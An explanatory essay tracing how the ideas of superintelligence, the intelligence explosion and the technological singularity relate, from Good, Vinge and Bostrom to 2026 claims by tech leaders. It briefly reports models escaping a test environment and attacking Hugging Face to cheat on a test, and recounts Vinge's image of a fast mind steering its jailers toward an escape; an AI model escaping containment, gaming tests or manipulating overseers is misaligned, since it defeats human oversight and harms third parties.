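# Intelligence explosion, technological singularity and superintelligence: how the three are related

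## What do the three terms mean?

Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the technological singularity are three linked ideas about a future in which machines, or technologically altered people, think far better than anyone does today. Superintelligence is a level of intellectual ability that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. An intelligence explosion is a process in which intelligence rises at a rapid and accelerating rate because artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI. A technological singularity is a supposed event that breaks with history so sharply that the old ways of predicting or controlling what happens stop working.

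The three terms mean different things, but people often treat them as one because a popular story contains them all. In that story, engineers build an AI that is as good at AI research as they are. It designs a better one, the designs come faster and faster, and within months something vastly cleverer than humanity is running the world. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) arranges the terms in much this way, as a causal chain in which self-improvement drives the explosion and the singularity is the end state. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that the explosion itself is now often called the singularity. The story may turn out to be true, but it is a prediction and doesn't follow from what the terms mean.

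Fluency in a foreign language is also a level. One person reaches it after fifteen years of evening classes, another after a year in Lisbon. Progress speeds up in Lisbon through a feedback loop, because the more Portuguese a newcomer understands, the more they learn from each conversation. The loop isn't strictly necessary, since the person who took evening classes became fluent without it. It doesn't guarantee fluency either, since many emigrants learn enough to shop and then stay at that level for decades. Whether fluency transforms someone's life depends on what they do with it.

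### Superintelligence as a level

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow from such a machine, but his definition does not specify how the first one comes to exist.

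The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The definition does not depend on what the intellect is made of, so a digital computer, a network of computers or a dish of cultured brain tissue could all qualify. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording slightly, requiring the intellect to think far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo does not meet this requirement because it plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else.

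Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that are superintelligent only as a group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, compares speed with numbers using the task of finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would find it only a bit sooner than one. The ten people would do much better at a job that can be split into parts, such as checking ten thousand invoices.

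In 1998 Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community were not superintelligences because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). Under the later definition of collective superintelligence, groups can qualify, but existing organisations do not. As reproduced on the EA Forum, the definition requires a group's performance to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system.

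Vinge had drawn a related distinction in 1993, between "weak superhumanity" and "strong superhumanity". A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs much faster. Even that would be a large advantage. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and who could surely, over some years of the prisoner's own time, devise helpful advice that happened to lead to an escape. Strong superhumanity requires more than speed. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog experience, though rewiring the mind first might change that.

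The three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but Bostrom holds that each could eventually produce the others, so that in the long run they can all do the same things. That seems right for a fast human scientist, who could spend a subjective millennium working out how to build a better mind. It is plainly wrong for a fast dog, because a fast mind can build a better one only if it can already do the research. Nobody knows exactly how much ability that takes.

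### Where the bar sits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level below superintelligence, is an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, places it at roughly the level of the median human. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons why this standard is imprecise. People differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single human level, and intelligence has many dimensions, which may relate to one another quite differently in a machine. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to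 differences of definition.

Definitions of superintelligence vary even more widely. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, a *Fortune* article about an OpenAI policy paper, describes it as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. Genewein and colleagues require much more, since their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts' combined labour is that of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

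The imaginary experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a fixed date, the human benchmark would keep rising, because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem. Ten years is too short to do that with 2010 equipment.

An AI that was clearly better than the best living specialist in every field, but existed as one copy running at human speed, would pass the test in *Fortune*. If its margin were large enough, it would also pass Bostrom's 1998 test. It would fall far short of the DeepMind test, which would compare one mind working for a year with, say, 30,000 experts working for a decade each, or 300,000 person-years of work. Still, Genewein and colleagues grant that even a system that only reached expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a kind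 of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions.

Suppose next that the owners buy more computers. They run 30,000 copies of the same AI at ten times human speed, and in one year the copies put in 300,000 person-years of thought. If the copies coordinate as well as the imaginary experts do, the system now roughly meets the DeepMind standard, though no individual mind has become smarter. That is a big assumption, because copies of one mind may all get stuck in the same place. Still, the route to superintelligence depends on how it is defined. Once human-level AI exists, faster hardware is enough for Vinge's weak superhumanity, but strong superhumanity needs a better mind, which somebody or something has to work out how to build.

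Some definitions of superintelligence include self-improvement as a requirement. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses the term for its top grade, which a system earns by beating teams of human experts in every tested family of tasks, by a statistically significant margin, while its own self-improvement keeps accelerating. A machine that outperformed every research institute on Earth would not qualify if its makers had frozen its design. That may be a sensible thing to measure, but the definition can't help settle whether superintelligence requires self-improvement, because it assumes that it does.

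### Self-improvement and explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that writers use the term inconsistently. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, uses a strict definition in *When AI builds itself* (2026), where the term means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. By that standard, the company wrote, "we are not there yet". But the same document describes Claude writing most of the company's code and speeding up its research, so recursive self-improvement has already begun under a looser definition.

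The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and his usage is the most convenient. It covers cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where AI does all of it. It also applies whether the loop explodes, only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, or fizzles out.

A self-improvement loop can be real and still level off. Suppose a new AI model makes its developers 20% more productive, the better model they build as a result adds another 10%, the next one 5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every generation improves on the last, yet the developers never become one and a half times as productive as they were at the start. If the gains instead grew from 20% to 30% to 45% and so on, productivity would rise faster and faster. Both sequences begin with 20%, so a single round of self-improvement is little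 evidence of which one is under way. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly argues that even if experiments demonstrate gains in a system's ability to improve systems over a limited number of generations, this does not imply sustained acceleration.

Definitions also differ on how much runaway growth counts as an explosion, by more than their users tend to notice. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a working definition in which AI develops more advanced AI, faster and better each time, and capabilities grow exponentially as a result. Exponential growth alone is a weak requirement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it) has been growing about tenfold a year, and human researchers drove that growth for most of the past decade.

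At the other extreme, Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. They call the more modest case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Their strict definition is clear and suits equations, but it is too strong as a description of the world, since Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. Most people seem to mean something in between, a fast rise that accelerates because of the loop.

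Defined this way, an explosion depends on the strength of the feedback, which need not increase with the system's intelligence. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress becomes self-amplifying when each improvement in research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next step. In principle, an AI well short of superintelligence could cross this threshold, while a superintelligence could remain below it indefinitely if its research problems had become hard enough.

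Speed is another separate matter. "Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a "hard" takeoff is a fast and sudden one. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, notes that a hard takeoff does not require self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by people may produce big enough leaps to get there first. Self-improvement can also be gradual, at least at first. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

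### Three questions

An intelligence explosion is not necessary for superintelligence if even one other route works. Genewein and colleagues list three routes besides recursive improvement: scaling up present methods, finding new ones, and combining many AI systems into a collective. Vinge's 1993 list also includes enhanced human brains and close links between people and computers. A route that is possible in theory may still not work in practice, or may be so slow that an explosion produces superintelligence first.

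AISafety.info describes an intelligence explosion as AI improving itself "all the way to superintelligence", so by that definition an explosion always leads to superintelligence. If the definition leaves out those words, an explosion might not. AI's abilities could rise steeply and at an accelerating rate but level off too early, or AI could become very good at programming and mathematics while staying mediocre at everything else.

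Whether an intelligence explosion or a superintelligence implies a singularity depends on what "singularity" means. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so for him one almost automatically implied the other. Other writers define the singularity by the pace of change, or as a point where a curve on a graph goes to infinity. If it must be a break in history, the implication depends on how quickly a superintelligence arrives and what effect it can have on a world where factories, laboratories and governments work at their own speed.

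## How did "singularity" become attached to superintelligence?

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turning point in technology is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that the world seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

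Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, so nobody can tell which words were von Neumann's. The sentence describes technology and ordinary life changing faster and faster, and doesn't mention superhuman minds. Von Neumann spent his last working years on a theory of automata, but nothing in the sentence connects that work to the accelerating change.

Ulam and von Neumann both knew "essential singularity" as a technical term. In the mathematics of complex functions, it means a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, however close one looks. Mathematicians can often extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, by analytic continuation, but they can't carry it through a point like that. A page after mentioning the singularity, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation".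 So one natural reading, though it is only a reading, is that a singularity in history is a point where extending the past stops working as a way to forecast.

Interest in accelerating change was already old by then. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of predictions about it, goes back to 1904, when the historian Henry Adams based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction, which can keep doubling for a long time without any increase in intelligence.

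### Vinge puts minds at the centre

In 1983, Vinge applied the word to greater-than-human intelligence in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes his comparison: people can see into it no better than into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The image now came from physics, where a singularity is the place inside a black hole at which the known laws break down.

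In the 1993 paper, written for a NASA symposium, Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence but objects that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. He argues that accelerating technology without superhuman minds would produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this idea from Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book predicted a golden age that would also be the end of progress. If Stent was right about ordinary human minds, their limits would eventually stop the acceleration von Neumann described, and it would take superhuman minds to keep it going.

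Vinge supports this with a comparison to evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. A mind that could run those experiments much faster still would be a comparable advance. Vinge, a science-fiction writer himself, also cites the experience of other writers in the field. They used to set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but he reports that more and more of them now felt "an opaque wall across the future" and thought it was near.

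He lists four ways in which a superhuman mind might come about:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

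Computers, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware. Vinge relied mainly on the steady trend in hardware when he said he'd be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought building up from human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" than AI, and that the internet might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else did.

None of the four ways to create superhuman intelligence requires AI that builds better AI. In Vinge's account that comes afterwards, when superhuman minds speed up progress, including the creation of still greater minds. But he is inconsistent about which step defines the Singularity. Early in the paper he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and a few pages later the essence is the "intellectual runaway". A superhuman mind that couldn't make a better one would fit only the first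 description. Vinge saw no reason why it should fail to do so, so he had little need to choose between them.

### Kurzweil's merger and Chalmers's explosion

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up Vinge's term in his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. In Kahn's summary (*Welcome to the singularity*, 2026), AI comes to exceed the collective intelligence of humanity, and people escape the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Vinge had included something like this among his four ways, but Kurzweil made it central.

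*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives Kurzweil's dates as about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the merger, and he kept to both in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Vinge, by contrast, could imagine the post-human era beginning a day or two after some laboratory's machine unexpectedly woke up. Kurzweil can allow sixteen years between the two steps because his singularity doesn't depend on one machine. He expects it to come from the acceleration of technology in general, so in a way he went back to von Neumann's subject and kept Vinge's superhuman minds as one of the results.

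In 2010 Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". The loose sense covers any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. The very strict sense refers to a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, which is close to how Ord still uses the word. Chalmers settled on a moderate sense, the intelligence explosion that Good had described in 1965, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

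Chalmers's usage shifted "singularity" from superhuman minds to the process that might create them. Suppose surgeons enhanced a few hundred people until they were more intelligent than everyone else alive, but these people never designed a successor. This would achieve Vinge's superhumanity without starting Chalmers's singularity.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing several different ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

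The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. In its view, people underestimate future change because they expect roughly as much as they have already lived through. The school's stronger claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

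Yudkowsky assigns Vinge to the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a technology that improves on those brains will change the future more fundamentally than better gadgets would. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about a world of smarter-than-human minds, because you would have to be as smart as they are, just as you have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

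The Intelligence Explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

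Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support one another. If technology is speeding up, people will sooner find ways to improve on the brain, and better brains will speed technology up again and make the future stranger. But none of the core claims implies another. Technology could accelerate for a century without anyone building a mind better than a human one, and the acceleration alone would fit von Neumann's sentence. A superhuman mind could also transform the world without being able to improve itself.

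The strong claims conflict with each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The forecaster is predicting a world that the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable. He also assumes that progress will stay on its old curve, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is that progress will leave that curve as soon as the researchers think at the speed of transistors.

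Yudkowsky gives no example of a clash between the strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims, and this clash seems milder than the others. Strictly, they do conflict, because predicting that self-improvement will end in superintelligence means predicting something about a world with superhuman minds, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon claim. But a spectator can be confident that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict any of its moves. Similarly, a person can hold both claims if the Event Horizon claim is only that a superintelligence's specific actions are unpredictable.

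Some uses of the word don't belong to any school. An old FAQ of the Extropians, a futurist movement, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition because it comes with no argument. He also credits Vinge with coining the word, although Ulam's report appeared twenty-five years before Vinge's *Omni* piece.

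### The academic definition

Academics took up the subject late. Chalmers noted that Good's article had gone largely unappreciated and that most of the discussion since had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the independent Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to *Against the singularity hypothesis*). *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) brought the debate into an academic book series, with essays and critical commentaries on the intelligence explosion, transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human biology) and whole brain emulation (simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail for it to think). The book covers more than one hypothesis, but its opening part is about artificial superintelligence, and two of the four chapters in that part have "intelligence explosion" in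 their titles.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* draws a three-part definition from this work. A singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, predicts that its growth will accelerate, and predicts that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity could be intelligence or something else.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), Eden's later review of the debate, defines the singularity by a different trio: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. According to a footnote, the earlier definition left out superintelligence because it seemed to be implied. The connection Vinge had to argue for in 1993 had become so familiar that scholars could omit it from a definition. The change matters because von Neumann's accelerating technology meets the earlier definition but not the later one.

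### The word in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, declared that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". In June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that we were past the event horizon. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* interprets it as a metaphor for the moment when an AI system can improve itself autonomously. That is not what Yudkowsky meant by the phrase, and it doesn't quite fit Altman's essay, which calls the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman also forecasts systems with novel insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and people still swimming in lakes in the 2030s.

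In Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", the change is gentle because it feels gradual to the people living through it. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, and soon the paragraph is routine. "The singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly", Altman writes, along an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every point on it, and it would have looked the same to someone in 1926, so if this is the singularity, it is hard to say when it starts.

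In July 2026, Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", adding that "this is the moment". Two news outlets reporting the remark explained the singularity differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in *Fortune* the same day, described it as AI surpassing humans. The first definition refers to a process and the second to a level of capability.

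Other technology leaders have made similar claims. Musk said in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are in its "foothills". The founders of the payments company Stripe told shareholders that it had begun on 1 January. Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* quotes them conceding that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked". Stripe's evidence is a surge in new companies. Kahn reports that incorporations through one of its products more than doubled and that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. Cheap, useful AI tools could cause such large increases without being superintelligent or improving themselves.

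Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defined the singularity more clearly than most in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He described it as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge's sentence begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark's own description requires only the rapid pace, not greater-than-human intelligence, which makes it close to von Neumann's earlier use of the word.

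This meaning also has the best evidence. In the same month, according to Kahn, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an AI model, addressing more than 370 open problems, and some mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through the proofs. They are visibly struggling to keep up. Clark's evidence from biology and robotics is thinner. It consists of AI-designed viruses, drugs in trials and laboratory equipment that AI can run remotely.

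| What "singularity" means | Does it require superintelligence? | Does it require an explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology accelerates until life can't go on as before (von Neumann, in Ulam's account) | No | No |
| Superhuman minds end the human era (Vinge) | Yes | Not to create the first such mind, though Vinge expects a runaway afterwards |
| Machines outthink humanity and people merge with them (Kurzweil) | Yes | No, the general acceleration of technology is enough |
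| AI designs better AI, over and over (Chalmers) | Not at the start, though Chalmers expects it as the result | Yes, by definition |
| Intelligence goes to infinity in finite time (Ord) | Yes, since it passes every level on the way | Yes, an unlimited one |
| Science moves too fast for people to keep up (Clark) | No | No |

Altman has no row because he never settles on a meaning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this his main complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written after the podcast. Marcus tries several definitions and finds that none has been met. People can still switch technology off, so it isn't beyond human control. Humans haven't merged with AI, the future isn't yet impossible to foresee, and no machine surpasses every human at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. Days before the podcast came out, OpenAI had disclosed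 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, didn't count this as the singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and had neither goals of their own nor the ability to sustain themselves.

Many researchers prefer to avoid the word. AISafety.info notes that people have used it inconsistently and that it has largely dropped out of use among those who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some critics object that it suggests a quantity going to infinity. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) dismisses this objection as trivial, on the grounds that endless acceleration is only an idealisation, but readers who meet the word in both Ord's equations and a Stripe letter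 could still be confused.

The word "singularity" also has a poor reputation. Chalmers suspected that its highly speculative flavour had put academics off, and Yudkowsky complained about people who hear it and think only of a geek religion. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still finds that, despite some efforts, nobody has investigated the assumptions behind the story in detail. Not every head of a leading laboratory favours the word. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", which commits him to a rate of growth but not to superintelligence or a break in history.

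## Do the classic arguments show that superintelligence must come through an explosion?

The best-known arguments about an intelligence explosion are meant to show that one would happen once machines became capable enough. Most of the people who made them didn't ask whether superintelligence could arrive without an explosion. None of the arguments rules out other routes, though several give reasons to think an explosion would produce superintelligence first.

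### Good's machine comes first

Good's 1965 argument is only three sentences long. Split into steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

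Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine, which as he defines it amounts to superintelligence, and concludes that an explosion would follow. To show that an explosion is necessary for superintelligence, Good would have had to add that people can't build an ultraintelligent machine themselves. He assumed that they could, which is why he called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make".

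The final step also has a gap, because a machine can be better than people at design without being able to design something better than itself. Chalmers fills the gap by pointing out that people designed the first machine. If that machine can design a more intelligent machine than any that people can design, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the next machine can do the same. This works unless design has a ceiling. For example, a chess grandmaster can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the child already plays it perfectly. The argument also assumes that people designed the first machine without much help from earlier AI. Otherwise, the new machine has to outdo the people and their AI together, which is harder.

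Good (1959) had already predicted an "explosion" in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Once a machine was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one. The machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. In this version, unlike the later one, the explosion could come first and produce the superintelligence, because a machine good enough to design a better one might be well short of superintelligence itself. But Good gave no reason why people couldn't have reached the same level more slowly by improving the machine themselves.

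He did give a reason to expect a sudden change. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He was too pessimistic about how soon machines would be useful, because AI became useful to huge numbers of people well before any system could design its successor unaided.

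### Chalmers's path to AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument with more steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

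1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are things like wars and bans.

Chalmers's case for human-level AI relies mainly on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers with foresight should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and that our existence doesn't show otherwise, because any observers would find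 themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his 2012 reply to commentators. Neither the emulation argument nor the evolutionary one involves AI that improves AI.

The step from AI to AI+ doesn't require an explosion either. It depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as intelligent as the original. But if engineers reach human level through machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers also notes that people might skip human-level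 AI and enhance their own brains with drugs, surgery or implants.

Humans can design every system up to and including AI+. AI+ already meets the loosest definition of superintelligence, the one in *Fortune*, which requires only that AI outperform the smartest humans. By that definition, superintelligence can be reached without an explosion.

Good's loop comes in only between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then goes:

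1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
3. If the sequence continues, it will eventually reach AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

The claim that each machine can create a sufficiently better one rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence increases, skill at designing intelligent systems increases in proportion. Suppose that people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, this machine is at least 10% better than people at design, so it can build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than the best one people can build, which is the first machine. The gains compound, and after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If a hundredfold increase is enough for superintelligence,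 the thesis doesn't have to hold beyond that point.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that the definition of the sequence excludes this, because each machine must beat the last by at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether each machine can build such a successor. Chalmers himself gives an example in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, so the machines eventually can't.

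Chalmers's main evidence that returns won't diminish like this is Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. He also objects that the example treats intelligence as the same thing as skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems, and it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything at all. Both criticisms seem right, because even sceptics accept that the thesis held at some moments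 in the past, but the argument needs it to hold for dozens of generations.

A teacher in Chalmers's audience at Berkeley parodied the explosion argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". This is hard to believe, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and at some point the pupils' brains set a limit. Chalmers allows that AI design may be different. One obvious difference is that an AI designer can change the pupil's brain as well as the lessons.

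Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that brings with it a greater ability to build systems with still more G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that always rises a little if G rises enough. Without this connection, G can explode while H stays roughly the same. AI would then become extremely good at writing AI software but no better at anything else, which would be an explosion without superintelligence. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities increase together to make any explosion an interesting one, but he regards this as an open question.

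A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, and Chalmers thinks these are the most likely. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might decide that building a successor was against its own interests. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the US government probably wouldn't prevent such AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. A defeater can also block an explosion without blocking superintelligence. If governments banned AI from doing AI research, human researchers could still keep extending their methods by hand.

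So the loop is one way from AI+ to AI++, and Chalmers describes something close to another. He argues that even if human minds are already near the best possible design, a machine might do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He attributes this to explosions of speed and population. But people could also produce the extra speed and the extra copies by building ordinary chip factories over decades, without any machine designing a better machine.

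### Bostrom's rate of improvement

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the sequence of machines and asked how fast a system's intelligence rises:

Rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The argument for an explosion is roughly this:

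1. A system improves faster when it gets more design effort or when each improvement takes less effort.
2. Once a system does much of its own design work, the effort rises as its intelligence rises.
3. At that stage, recalcitrance will be low, and it may be falling.
4. So the system's intelligence will rise at an accelerating rate.

The first line is close to a definition and would apply equally to steam engines. It leaves open who has to supply the effort. If human level is 1, superintelligence is 100, and a fixed team of human engineers adds one unit a year, they reach superintelligence in 99 years, at a steady pace and without any help from the machine.

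Suppose instead that the machine does all the work and its design effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential, but Thorstad reports Bostrom's own caveat that the rate could be quite modest. At 2% a year, the machine would take about 233 years to get from 1 to 100, longer than the human engineers would take. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort and progress is steady again. Bostrom gets much more dramatic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent finds each further step half as hard. Intelligence then doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within eighteen, and in the model goes to infinity almost immediately afterwards.

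The same formula therefore covers a takeoff of eighteen months and one of two centuries. Bostrom expected a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months to years), but he based this on a judgement about recalcitrance, and the formula would still hold if that judgement were wrong.

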